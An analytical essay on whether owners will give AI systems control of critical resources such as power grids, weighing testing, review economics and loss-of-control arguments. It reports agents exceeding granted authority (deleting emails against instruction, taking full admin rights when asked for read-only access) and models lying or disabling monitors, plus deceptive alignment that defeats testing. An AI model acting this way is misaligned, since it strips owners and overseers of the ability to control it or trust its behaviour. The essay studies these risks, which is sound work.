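# Whether owners will give AI systems control of critical resources, and what could stop them

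## What it means to give an AI system control of a resource

Companies, governments and private users now let AI systems write and run software, send messages and place orders, as well as answer questions. How far this will go matters most for resources such as electricity grids, payment systems, weapons and large computing clusters, because many accounts of AI catastrophe assume that an AI system ends up running some of them. Whether the people in charge would allow that, and what could stop them, should be examined separately.

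Staff in the control room of a regional power grid keep the supply of electricity equal to demand, minute by minute. They order power stations to raise or lower output, connect and disconnect high-voltage lines, and in an emergency cut off some districts to keep power on in the rest. A bad enough mistake stops hospitals, water pumps and phone networks across the region. That makes the grid a critical resource, meaning one whose misuse or failure would seriously harm people beyond its owner. The owner is the person, firm or government with the legal right to decide who or what operates the resource, which here is the grid company. If the company brings in an AI system, it will probably get it from a developer, the organisation that trains the system and sets the terms on which others may use it.

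Power grids have long used automation. A protective relay, for example, cuts off a faulty line in a fraction of a second without anyone's approval. But a relay does only one thing, following a rule that an engineer wrote. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and some tools, then chooses and carries out its own steps. Its goal might be to keep the lines below their limits at the lowest cost, and nobody can list in advance everything it might do to meet that goal.

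### Five degrees of authority

Suppose a power line is close to overheating on a hot afternoon. The grid company could have given its AI system any of five degrees of authority.

| Degree | What happens in the control room |
|---|---|
| Advises | The system recommends lowering output at one power station and raising it at another. An operator gives the orders, or doesn't. |
| Acts after approval | The system prepares the orders and sends them once an operator accepts. |
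| Acts unless vetoed | The system displays the orders and sends them after sixty seconds unless an operator cancels. |
| Acts and reports | The system sends the orders at once and writes them in a log for the shift supervisor. |
| Acts and widens its own permissions | The system sends the orders, finds that a further power station would help, and gives itself access to that station's controls. |

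Giving an AI system control of a resource means letting it act on the resource without a person approving each action. The least autonomous arrangement that counts is one where the system acts unless an operator vetoes the action. If the operator is distracted and does nothing, the action goes ahead, whereas a system that needs approval would not act.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes a similar way to grade autonomy, by reading the code that connects a model to its tools and scoring it for the impact the system can have and the oversight it is under. The degrees in the table cover only oversight, so an agent that sends meeting reminders and reports afterwards has the same degree of authority as one that re-routes a city's power and reports afterwards, although the second is riskier. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026),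 lists other factors that matter, including how severe a failure would be, how hard it is to check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. An operator can reverse a change in a power station's output within the hour, but cannot undo the damage to a burnt-out transformer that quickly.

### Who signs and who decides

A person at the control desk may sign every order and still decide very little. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide under law, contract or job description, from real authority, which is effective influence over what people decide. Park (2026) applies this distinction to AI in *Behavioural feasible set*. Real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, so a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it while managers keep the formal sign-off. In the control room, the operator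 might choose from three ways to relieve the hot line, unaware that the system had left out a cheaper one, paying a factory to cut its use for an hour.

There is now experimental evidence that this happens to experts. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts evaluate a programme with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. The programme advised members of a fictional farming cooperative (Turner 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). The analysts had to make choices such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and both options were defensible each time. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this.

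On four analytical choices, the analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much weaker, a shift of 17 percentage points that could be luck with 50 people (p = 0.069). Yet the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, against 61% for always guessing the more common answer, because the earlier choices had mostly settled the recommendation by the time the analysts signed it. Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

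None of the options was wrong, so the results don't show that the analysts did bad work. According to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and analysts who worked with the AI were faster and made fewer serious errors. This may be more worrying for a grid company than bad work would be, because deferring to the system can improve the work while shifting real authority from staff to the AI, without changing anyone's job description.

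### Two routes to losing control

An AI system may take authority that nobody gave it, by ignoring its limits, breaking into accounts or deceiving its supervisors. Or people may give it the authority and stop supervising it.

Small cases of AI agents taking control they were not given are already common. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, let an open-source agent look through her email in February 2026 and told it to delete nothing until she said so. The agent seems to have lost the instruction from its working memory as it compressed a large inbox. It began deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone. The same blog describes an October 2026 paper from Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, whose researchers found that agents exceeded the authority their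 users had granted in 19.2% of test runs. The Insider reports that Anthropic has disclosed that its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website. An agent can overstep without being hostile, and in Yue's case nobody had hacked it. These cases also involve email and web forms, which are very different from a defended control room.

Handing over control gets less attention in the literature. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveys existing definitions of "loss of control" and finds that most describe an AI system escaping its constraints. The paper instead defines control as people's ability to set goals they could plausibly attain and then reliably achieve them. On this definition, control requires the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with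 obstacles; and subsystems whose goals fit the overall one.

A grid company could fail these tests without any break-in. Suppose its AI system has acted and reported well for ten years. On paper, the company still sets the goals, but the AI system now does the sensing, deciding and intervening, and the staff who could have run the grid by hand have retired. If the system fails, or turns out to pursue a different goal, the company cannot keep the power on by itself. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. They discuss a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues that describes the same process for whole economies, cultures and states. The definition is very broad, and its proponents accept that by this standard loss of control has existed for a long time, so we can't use it to judge how likely a catastrophe is. But it does show that a handover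 can be dangerous even if the AI system never rebels.

The wider argument about catastrophe usually has four steps: developers build very capable AI systems; at least one is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and owners did not intend; that system gains control of enough critical resources to do enormous harm; and people cannot stop it in time. The third step may depend on owners handing over control. A system able to break into any power grid would not need their permission, but a weaker one would, so the argument fails for weaker systems unless owners are willing to give it. A common objection is that nobody has to grant an AI system control, least of all on its first day. This objection applies to handovers, but not to systems that can take resources without permission.

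The two routes can also combine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked Claude, its AI model, to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic says an automated check caught this. Without such a check, an owner who lets an agent manage permissions may find that it has taken much more control than the owner granted.

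### Who could refuse

An AI system can get control of a grid by permission only if a developer supplies a system for that use, the owner connects it to the controls, and the state doesn't forbid it. In principle, any one of the three can prevent this by refusing, but their refusals differ in reach. A developer's refusal binds only its own customers, who may find another supplier. An owner's refusal covers one grid. A state can refuse for every grid in its territory, but not for its neighbours' grids. When a government owns the resource, whether a grid or weapons, the owner and the state are the same body, so only two parties can refuse.

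Developer and owner are easy to run together, because the owner seems to hold all the switches once it has bought the system. Park argues that it doesn't. Vendors set a model's values in training, the organisation that buys it can only adjust prompts and workflows, and its staff can only choose what to ask. He puts a number on how hard it is to overrule the vendor. If a model recommends one of two options with probability *p* under neutral wording, then moving it to an even split means shifting its behaviour by at least

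½ ln [1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))],

in nats, a unit of information. That comes to 0.51 when the model favours its option 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. If the vendor's training leaves less room than this, no prompt will reverse the recommendation. Park compared a version of Meta's Llama model from before this training with one from after it, and the trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation under legitimate pressure from context. For commercial models he could only infer the limit from how rigidly they behaved. A grid company that wants its system to risk some equipment before it cuts off a district may therefore find that the developer has, in effect, already decided.

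### What users let agents do in late 2026

The best available figures on how much authority people give agents come from Anthropic's studies of its own products. They mostly concern software, where agents are used most.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed usage from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but a session that someone watched without seeing a problem looks the same in the data as one that nobody watched. The study also covered nearly a million individual actions by agents that other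 firms had built on Anthropic's models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of these actions, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. An AI model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, users made some 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

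Claude Code used to ask before running a command or changing a file, which is "acts after approval", but Anthropic then changed the default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, where an automated check, rather than a person, allows or blocks each action. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. One of its reasons was that users were approving 97% of requests anyway, and a quarter of interactive sessions already began with the permission checks switched off. By the definition above, these users are granting control, though usually of a folder of code.

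*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents in interactive use at the company were working six hours for every employee hour. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. A company that makes these systems is already short of review capacity, the number of decisions that people can properly check in a given time.

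It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a control room. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in the February study, and no other field exceeded a few per cent. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's version of the code, but a grid operator has no equivalent after a blackout. Anthropic still advises customers to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

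## The argument that control can be withheld at the start

A newly trained AI system is a set of files on its developer's computers. It has no money, power stations or weapons, and unless it can break in somewhere, it gets them only if somebody connects it to them. Many people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe start from here. At full strength, their argument goes like this:

1. A new AI system has no resources of its own.
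2. Without resources, it cannot do large-scale harm.
3. People decide whether to give it control of any.
4. People test a system before they give it control of anything important.
5. So a catastrophe soon after a system appears would require somebody to put an untested system in charge of a critical resource, a mistake that people have strong reasons to avoid.

The last step relies on self-interest rather than goodwill. A grid company that lets a faulty system run its control room will lose equipment and customers, and possibly its licence, and that prospect should make it careful.

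### Who makes the argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that without human cooperation, even a power-hungry AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". It would need faster processors, electricity and robots to act through, and it could get none of these unless its future victims worked to give it control of much of the engineered world.

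Pinker also thinks that the usual disaster story contradicts itself. In the story, people skilled enough to build an all-powerful machine foolishly put it in charge of everything without testing it. The machine is intelligent enough to rewire human brains, but it floods a town because it misreads a simple instruction to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker replies that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence.

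His point about the machine is weaker than his point about the designers. He argues in his own essay that being smart is different from wanting something, and that goals come from outside intelligence. If so, a system could understand exactly what its owner wants and still pursue something else. This doesn't affect his point about the designers, which concerns what people would do.

Pinker cites the safety record of rich countries as evidence that people would be careful. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since they peaked in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits governments and engineers who studied accident statistics and changed rules and designs in response. That is a good reason to expect AI to become safer with use. But the statistics existed only because many people had already died, usually a few at a time. A society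 can't learn this way from a rare accident that does most of its damage the first time.

In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee applies the argument to today's AI agents. He is answering a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which warned that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on checking AI decisions or lose to rivals that did. Lee replies that they can simply decline to hand over that much power. People have always delegated work to others who might have their own agendas, and have developed keys, passwords, audits and reviews to deal with the risk. He thinks ordinary access rules may work even better for agents than for employees, since a company can run a fresh copy of an agent for each task and give it only the access that task needs.

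Lee expects organisations to keep making large decisions as they do now, by writing a proposal and reviewing it before carrying it out. A factory takes months or years to build, so a week spent reviewing an AI-drafted blueprint hardly delays it. This argument is convincing for building a power station but much less so for running one. An operator has only minutes to relieve an overheating line, so even a short review could delay the response too long.

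When Lee tried Claude Code, he often didn't understand the commands it asked him to approve, got tired of approving them, and gave it blanket permission for many of the common ones. He concludes that people should rely less on approving each step and more on limiting what an agent can reach. Near the end, he says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every intellectual task. One reader objected that he should have said so at the start, because limits on access only work if the system can't get around them, and human approval only helps if the system can't persuade people to approve what they shouldn't. Lee makes a good case about agents that remain too weak to overcome their restraints, but he offers little about stronger ones.

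Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that AI systems will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. But they argue that this would lead to loss of control only if the systems also gained power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that capable systems will gain power, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful.

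Narayanan and Kapoor propose regular audits, live monitoring and automatic cut-outs that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They don't suggest that a person should approve every action. They say that would lose most of the benefit of automation, so the person would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. Factory workers now spend much of their time watching and adjusting machines that do what used to be manual labour, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of all work to consist of controlling AI in a similar way. They therefore expect owners to grant control, in the sense used here, but to keep the ability to supervise and step in. Pinker and Lee are closer to saying that people will keep control of important things from the outset.

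In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), calls it deeply wrong to treat AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that their policy advice may be right for other reasons. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from Eric Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, applies a similar idea to much stronger systems. It proposes managing them through the structures that large human projects already use, with delegated authority, accountability and review.

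Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that the market rewards caution comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for careful deployment, leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was about to shut down when they wrote, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety was part of the reason in each case. But these are only a few companies, in an industry where crashes are visible and regulators can revoke licences. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently, because it is very hard to trace a harm to a particular feed. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover weapons, one of the resources that matter most here.

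AI Impacts' wiki page *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) includes a short counterargument to the case it sets out. People already own software that far outperforms them at its task, and it hasn't disempowered them. A route planner chooses turns better than most drivers could, but the driver still chooses the destination. This is decent evidence that being outperformed doesn't by itself make people lose control. It is weaker evidence about agents, which can take on many kinds of task, whereas a route planner only plans routes.

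The journalist Derek Thompson adds economic evidence. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, he writes, American growth is average and unemployment is below 5%. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still "cannot operate without supervision". Chollet may be right that the systems need supervision, but that doesn't mean they get it. Many Claude Code users had switched off its permission checks even before Anthropic changed the default.

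### Whether a new system starts with nothing

The AI Impacts page's main author, Katja Grace, gives the best defence of the premises about resources. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares a genius in the Stone Age with an average person in present-day America. The genius may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the average American can order drinks from across the oceans. Grace argues that most of what a person can do comes from the society around them, including its technology, its money and the rights it gives them. An AI system would depend on the same things, and people may choose not to provide them. It might have no wages, property or vote, and everything it earned could go to its owner.

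Grace also doubts that cleverness makes up for this. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. A system somewhat smarter than any person should therefore be a long way from producing new weapons by itself. But she accepts that such systems might gain power slowly, and that people might willingly hand it to them.

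This argument fits a system installed where no AI has worked before, but new systems increasingly replace old ones. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the world to stop developing AI before it becomes too powerful to control, observes that most organisations switch whenever a better model comes out, and that AI itself makes switching easier. Suppose the grid company connected a model to its controls three years ago and now installs its successor. Unless somebody deliberately starts again from zero, the successor gets the same access on its first day because of tests that its predecessor passed. The premise that a new system has no resources therefore holds only while the successor is a set of files on the developer's computers, before the company switches it on.

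The premise that harm needs resources is sound, but people often overestimate how much a system would need. Pinker assumes a machine would need control of "vast portions of the engineered world" because he imagines it ruling that world and supplying its own factories. But a system could do terrible damage with control of one regional grid, and it wouldn't need to survive the blackout it caused. Lee accepts that an AI agent might also cause large-scale harm by inventing a new virus or helping someone else invent one. He says this might justify tighter control of laboratories, which would also withhold a resource, though from people as well as machines.

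### What a passed test tells an owner

Pinker calls the designers in the disaster story foolish on the assumption that they don't test the machine. If they do test it and it passes, his criticism no longer applies.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system would have to prove itself in less critical decisions long before an organisation trusted it with consequential ones. They regard this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. In their example, a robot is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it, and it would never run anything important.

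Testing of this sort catches faults that appear early and often, but it misses others, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows. Epic, an American supplier of medical-records software, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), use the example to explain why careful institutions adopt AI slowly. But the doctors who got the false alarms were already using the tool, so the real test came after control had been granted.

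A high average accuracy can hide erratic behaviour. A system that is right 95% of the time may fail on the same easy cases every day, or fail unpredictably on anything, and an owner would want to know which. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because agents lag in reliability.

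Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. Suppose the grid company puts its system through 1,000 simulated emergencies and the system handles every one correctly. If *p* is the true chance of a serious error in one emergency, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which is still 5% when *p* is 0.003. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the system makes serious errors in fewer than three emergencies per thousand, but it can't rule out two. For a system that will act thousands of times a year, two per thousand may be far too many. The calculation also assumes that real emergencies resemble the simulated ones, and the worst ones tend to be those that nobody thought to simulate.

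More authority also changes what a system can do. While it only advises, it cannot silence an alarm or overrule the shift supervisor, so years of good advice are poor evidence of how it would use those powers. Employers face the same problem when they promote someone. They usually assume, sometimes wrongly, that a person who was honest with the petty cash will be honest with the main account.

The worst case for testing is a misaligned system that can tell a test from real use. Such a system may behave well until it has enough authority to pursue its own goal, which is known as deceptive alignment. Suppose the grid company thinks there is a 10% chance that its system is misaligned. If a misaligned system would fail one test in ten and an aligned one would always pass, twenty passes in a row lower the 10% to about 1.3%. But if a misaligned system would recognise every test and behave well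 in all of them, it would pass as often as an aligned one, so the company's estimate should stay at 10% however many tests the system passes.

Lee discusses experiments in which Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, gave models one goal in their standing instructions and a conflicting one in the user's request. Some of the models lied about what they were doing or tried to disable the mechanisms that monitored them. Lee thinks the results are important, though the situations were contrived, but replies that organisations have long had to manage people who scheme. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argue that developers already test for it, that better AI will help to detect it, and that researchers can examine a model's internal workings in a way that nobody can examine an employee's mind.

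Looking inside a system is the right kind of answer, because it gives the owner evidence that the system can't fake just by behaving well. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that how much it helps depends on how the system is built and how much people invest in the methods. They also rely on other defences, such as financial controls and safety rules, which would work whatever the system's goals are. So testing alone can't justify giving control to a system that might recognise the tests. An owner would need either a reliable way to inspect the system or limits that hold even if the tests were misleading.

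### What people could do and what they will do

People do decide whether to grant control, at least to AI systems that can't take it. MIRI's essay, which presents its author's views and not those of the whole institute, accepts this but disputes what people infer from it. It argues that optimists confuse what could happen with what they should expect to happen. Hackers could all decide to leave a large bank alone, but no security consultant would advise the bank to count on it. The essay recommends forecasting by assuming that people will keep behaving as they do now, without adding convenient miracles.

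The comparison with hackers shows that something can be possible without being likely, which few optimists would deny. It doesn't show that owners are likely to hand over control, because a grid company that wants to keep the lights on has different motives from hackers who want to get into a bank. The essay argues that the owners' motive is profit. People connect AI to their systems because it makes them cheaper, faster and more reliable. In 2016, for instance, Google used AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. The essay's thesis is that powerful AI systems won't have to seize control, because people will hand it over "willingly and enthusiastically" and then miss whatever chance they have to take it back.

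The essay lists five positions that an optimist can fall back on, one after another:

1. People won't let AI into crucial systems at all.
2. If it does get in, they will keep control of it and won't let it act by itself in ways they don't understand.
3. If it does act in such ways, they will stop it and remove it.
4. If they can't remove it, they will agree on something more drastic, such as shutting down large parts of the power grid or the economy.
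5. They will do these things in time, and not when it is already too late.

The essay argues against the hope of keeping AI out by describing what has already happened. Early safety researchers disagreed about how strictly developers would isolate a powerful system. Some doubted that a laboratory would cut it off from every network, but it seemed obvious that nobody would simply let it loose on the internet. Developers now routinely let models write and run code, often with very little oversight, and their customers are rushing to connect the models to every tool and database they have. The essay argues against the hope of keeping AI under control with a hypothetical example of two trading firms, one of which checks its AI's advice while the other just follows it and makes far more money. It answers the remaining hopes by arguing that switching off something people depend on takes more agreement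 than today's institutions can produce.

Only one of the five fallback positions has to hold, but the fifth is really a condition on the others, which leaves four separate defences. If each had an even chance of failing, and they failed independently, all four would fail about 6% of the time. The essay's case is much stronger if they fail together, and it gives a plausible reason why they might. The more useful a system is, the more likely owners are to give it control, and the more they lose by restraining it, removing it or shutting it down. The essay supports this mainly with thought experiments. Its evidence is best for the first position, but even that evidence comes from server cooling and coding tools, which are very different from a defended power grid.

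The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, raises a different difficulty about who "people" are. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most careful organisations, such as hospitals and courts, although the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. It gives the example of the social network X, which released an untested update of Grok, its built-in AI. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" for hours, and X briefly took it down before restoring it. The project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided on it.

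Neither example involves control of a critical resource, since Grok was posting messages and a chatbot that a doctor consults only gives advice. But they do show that "people test before they grant" is true of only some people. If each of 100 grid companies had an independent 1% chance of putting an untested system in charge, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do it. But a reckless company would endanger only its own region. A few careless owners are enough for a disaster, but a worldwide catastrophe would need many owners to make the same mistake, or one owner with enormous reach.

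### Decisions go to whoever decides better

AI Impacts gives a more general reason to expect owners to hand over control, which it calls the argument from inferiority. In this argument, AI systems come to make decisions much better than people, or more cheaply, or faster. People therefore give them most decisions where competence matters, and the systems gain some others that nobody meant to give them because they are skilled at manipulating situations. Once AI systems make most decisions, people no longer control the future, and a future outside their control will be bad by their standards. AI Impacts gives the example of driving, where human control may soon become a disadvantage and then become rare.

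In this argument, each handover improves the decisions, so even a sensible owner would make it. It therefore doesn't matter if a new system starts with nothing, because people will give it resources once it has proved better at managing them.

Grace argues that an AI system has a serious handicap as an employee, because nobody understands it well enough to be sure of its goals. Even if it would do the job well, an owner who can't check this has a reason to prefer a person, or a person with simpler tools. She expects the handicap to matter most where trust is important and the AI's advantage is small, which is the case in many control rooms today. As the advantage grows, the handicap is less likely to stop owners from handing over control, and every year of good service makes the system seem more trustworthy, whether or not it is.

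AI systems could also make most decisions without people losing control, because people could keep the decisions about what to do and delegate those about how to do it. Claude Code's users divided the work roughly this way in the first part of 2026. This division may not last, even in the view of people who think AI will stay under control. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of someone like Tim Cook, the long-time head of Apple. If that account is right, Cook would keep his formal authority, but much of his real authority would go to whatever system prepared his decisions.

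AI Impacts quotes a 2023 example from Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, of how hard it is to choose such a system well. An eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company and needs somebody to run it until he grows up. Many adults apply because the company is worth so much. He can interview them, give them trial work and ask for references, but a candidate who means to rob him can do well at all of these, and the boy can't tell that candidate from an honest one.

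Cotra's example shows the limits of testing when the person who tests is less able than the candidates. It also makes two assumptions that an owner needn't accept today. The first is that the boy has to hire somebody, because he can't run the company himself. A grid company with experienced staff can reject every AI system it tests. The second is that he has to give the whole job to one manager. An adult in his place might split the work among several, have one check another's accounts, and keep the right to dismiss them all, much as Lee recommends for agents. The example better fits a grid company whose engineers retired years ago, because that company would need the system as much as the boy needs a manager, and would have nobody who could tell good work from bad.

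### Sudden and gradual grants of control

The argument for withholding control works well against the claim that the world's power companies would put a new AI system in charge of their grids within days of its completion. The companies have no need to hurry, they would bear much of the damage, and they can refuse without losing anything they already have. A single company might still be reckless, or install a new model with its predecessor's permissions. The argument is less secure for weapons, because a government at war may be in more of a hurry than a power company, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to have covered that case. Still, anyone who predicts a catastrophe in which many owners suddenly hand critical resources to an unfamiliar system should have to explain why the owners would do so.

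The argument does not account well for a gradual handover. If owners test a system before granting it control, they will presumably grant control when the tests go well. Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement that a system prove itself in increasingly consequential settings is sensible, but a system could meet it and still rise from scheduling maintenance to running the grid. At each stage the company would have a good record to rely on. It might never take a step that looked foolish at the time, so owners could make the mistake they have strong reasons to avoid without recognizing it.

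Lee denies that delegating work to agents is a slippery slope. In finance, medicine and aviation, he argues, the gains from moving faster are small compared with the legal and reputational damage from a serious error, so the people in charge will keep demanding proposals they can read and criticise. If he is right about that damage, owners could stop the process at any stage, even with a system that had passed every test. His argument depends on what owners gain and lose by keeping people in the decision, so it could be true for a hospital choosing new software and false for a grid company that has to balance supply and demand every minute.

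## When handing over control pays for a single owner

The two trading firms in MIRI's essay use equally good AI systems. One has a team study each recommendation before acting on it. The team asks the system for an explanation and, if that falls short, examines the system's code and runs simulations. The other firm executes whatever its system recommends. Once such systems reliably beat human traders, the essay argues, the second firm will make far more money because it can execute hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

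The essay treats this as a general rule about powerful systems, while Lee expects owners to keep reviewing anything important. Both may be right about different businesses. Lee's factory blueprint can wait a week for review, but a trading firm that spends a week reviewing one trade misses the others it could have made in that time. The essay gives no figures, so it helps to write the choice down.

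### The owner's choice as a formula

Suppose a system can make *N* decisions a day if nobody reviews them, and *M* if a person reviews each one. A decision gains the owner *v*. With probability *p* it is also a serious error that does damage *L*, and the owner bears a fraction *s* of that damage, its loss share. Review catches a fraction *q* of serious errors and costs *c* per decision. Each day, the owner can expect to earn

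*N*(*v* − *psL*) without review, and

*M*(*v* − (1 − *q*)*psL* − *c*) with review.

The figures below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Decisions per day without review | 1,000 |
| *M* | Decisions per day with review | 100 |
| *v* | Gain per decision | $10 |
| *p* | Chance of a serious error | 1 in 10,000 |
| *L* | Damage from a serious error | $150,000 |
| *s* | Share of the damage that the owner bears | 0.5 |
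| *q* | Share of serious errors that review catches | 0.8 |
| *c* | Cost of one review | $3 |

Serious errors cost this owner an average of $7.50 per decision. Review saves $6 of that and costs $3, so a reviewed decision earns $5.50 and an unreviewed one earns $2.50. But the owner makes ten times as many decisions without review, so it earns $2,500 a day without review and $550 with it.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) reach a related result in *Exploring the impact of artificial intelligence*, a theoretical model in which people delegate some decisions to machines even though human input would have improved those decisions. The owner in the example does this with every trade, without being careless or misjudging the system. The owner would choose review only if the system were less than 2.2 times as fast without review.

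For a factory blueprint, *N* and *M* are about equal, since the company makes such a decision only once every several years. Review is then worthwhile whenever the loss it prevents, *qpsL*, is greater than *c*. This is nearly always true for an expensive building, so Lee's argument holds in this case.

The formula understates what the careful firm can earn, because it assumes that every decision is worth the same. A firm that can make only 100 trades would pick the best ones, and if its staff could find trades worth about $30 each, it would earn as much as its rival. A grid company has less freedom to choose. A trading firm that skips a trade loses only the profit, but a grid operator who doesn't get to an overheating line may cause the blackout that the review was supposed to prevent.

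### Faster and more reliable systems

Changing one figure at a time gives the following daily earnings.

| Change | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,500 | $550 |
| System ten times faster, reviewers no faster | $25,000 | $550 |
| Serious errors ten times rarer | $9,250 | $685 |
| Serious errors twice as common | −$5,000 | $400 |
| Damage per error rises to $200,000 | $0 | $500 |

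More computing power raises *N* but doesn't help a person read faster. Greater reliability makes each review less valuable. If serious errors become ten times rarer, a review saves the owner only 60 cents but still costs $3, so the owner would stop reviewing even if it had enough staff to check everything.

MIRI's essay argues that a very capable system's best plans will often be too complex for people to follow, as a grandmaster's moves are for a novice. If so, reviewers would need more time for each decision (a higher *c*) and would catch fewer errors (a lower *q*). Better explanations or automated checks could have the opposite effect.

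The last two rows show that the base result is fragile. Review becomes the better choice once the damage from an error passes about $190,000, only a quarter more than the starting figure. Owners may also give a more reliable system more dangerous work, so that *L* rises as *p* falls. Progress in AI therefore favours unreviewed operation most clearly where the possible damage stays roughly the same, as when a firm keeps making trades of the same size.

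### Reviewing only some decisions

Real owners have more than two options. The trading firm could let its system make all 1,000 decisions and have its staff review 100 of them. If the staff picked the 100 at random, the firm would earn $2,800 a day, more than either firm in the essay. If they could identify in advance 100 decisions that accounted for half of all serious errors, the firm would earn $5,200 a day.

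The most profitable firm in this example does some checking, which undercuts the essay's suggestion that careful owners will lose to those who "throw caution to the wind". But even that firm hands the system control of 900 decisions a day, and its approach works only if staff can tell which decisions are dangerous. An unfamiliar kind of error, or a deliberate one by a misaligned system, could easily be among the 900.

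### What the average hides

With the original figures, the firm that doesn't review makes a serious error about once every ten days. It earns $10,000 on most days and loses $65,000 when there is an error. The firm would soon notice if errors became more common, and could start reviewing again.

Suppose instead that an error does $15 billion of damage but has a probability of one in a billion. The expected loss per decision hasn't changed, so the formula still gives $2,500 a day without review. But at 1,000 decisions a day, the owner would wait an average of 2,700 years for its first serious error. Its managers would see earnings of $10,000 a day throughout their careers, and anyone who proposed paying for reviewers would have no accident to point to.

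Owners also could not check the one-in-a-billion estimate against their own records. If the true probability of an error were about 80 times higher, there would still be a 5% chance of a century without one. At that probability, the owner's expected loss would be around $600 per decision, for a gain of $10, which would turn a good business into a terrible one.

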